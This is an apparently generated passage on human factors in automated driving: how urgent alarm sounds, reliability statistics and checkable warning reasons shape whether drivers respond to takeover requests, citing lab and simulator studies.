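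Drivers may take a more urgent sound to mean that more is at stake, which is a good reason to respond even if the alarm is probably false. But if the car uses the harsh sound for the same doubtful requests, the alarm will be false just as often. Drivers will soon learn this, and will have been startled each time. A more urgent sound can therefore keep helping only if the carmaker reserves it for requests backed by better evidence.

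Telling drivers how reliable the system is helps if they underestimate how often it is right. If they don't, it could lead them to respond to fewer requests, for example if they learn that only 9% of requests on the open road are justified. A carmaker could truthfully tell the commuter in the earlier example that 98% of all requests are justified, but it would lose credibility at the next groundless request on the open road. Explaining why it is worth responding even when a request is probably false might work better.

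Letting people check an alarm appears to work better than asking them to trust it. In one series of laboratory experiments, no more than half of the alarms were true, and most participants who had no way to check them left a significant number unanswered. Access to information about an alarm's validity greatly reduced this effect. However, checking takes time and attention.

Drivers can usually check a warning by looking at the road, which they have to do before taking over anyway. After a sensor failure, the road may look normal, so they depend on the display. Displaying the reason for a warning can help only if the reason is usually correct, since drivers in Taylor and colleagues' simulator took over later when the robot's information was unreliable.
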